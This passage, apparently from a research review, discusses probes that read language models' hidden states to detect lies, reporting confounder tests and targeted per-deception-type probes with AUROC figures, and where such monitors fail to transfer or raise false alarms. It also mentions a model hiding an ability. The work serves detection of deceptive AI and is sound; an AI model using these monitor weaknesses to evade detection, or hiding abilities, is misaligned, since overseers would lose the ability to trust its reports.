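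Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, because the training data already break both links. Its scores of at least 0.900 on both persona tests, across all three models, are stronger evidence because the training data contain no personas. But a general text-reading judge would probably also do very well on such basic facts, and von Klinski and colleagues didn't include one. They expect to find more confounding properties. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so some other property must have caused its errors.

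### One probe for each kind of lie

Another response to poor transfer is to stop looking for a universal detector. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, kept the instruction-pair method but varied the instructions, with pairs aimed at 16 kinds of deception such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. They tested the probes on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
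| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The larger gain is overstated because Natarajan and colleagues chose each dataset's probe after seeing its test results, which is like reporting the best of 30 layers. They checked how stable the choice was by picking the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The same probe ranked first on both halves in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. So the ranking isn't just luck, but an auditor would still need labelled lies to choose a probe.

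A fairer test is to choose the probe from a description of the lie. Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them. If the two were equally good and the datasets independent, a result at least that favourable would occur about 4% of the time. The matching probe was among the three best for only 8 of the 16 kinds, so many probes seem to detect something that several kinds of deception share.

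Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The hidden states in those nine therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest replies, even where the standard probe failed, although a text classifier might also have separated them. The standard probe did worst on a set of lies about known facts told under pressure, scoring 0.374. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697, which is still far from reliable.

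Targeted probes make most sense when an auditor knows what to look for, such as a model hiding an ability. An auditor who doesn't know could run every probe and flag a reply if any of them flags it, but false alarms would add up. If 16 independent probes each flagged 1% of honest replies, about 15% of honest replies would get at least one flag. The real figure would probably be lower, since Natarajan and colleagues found that many of their probes give similar scores.
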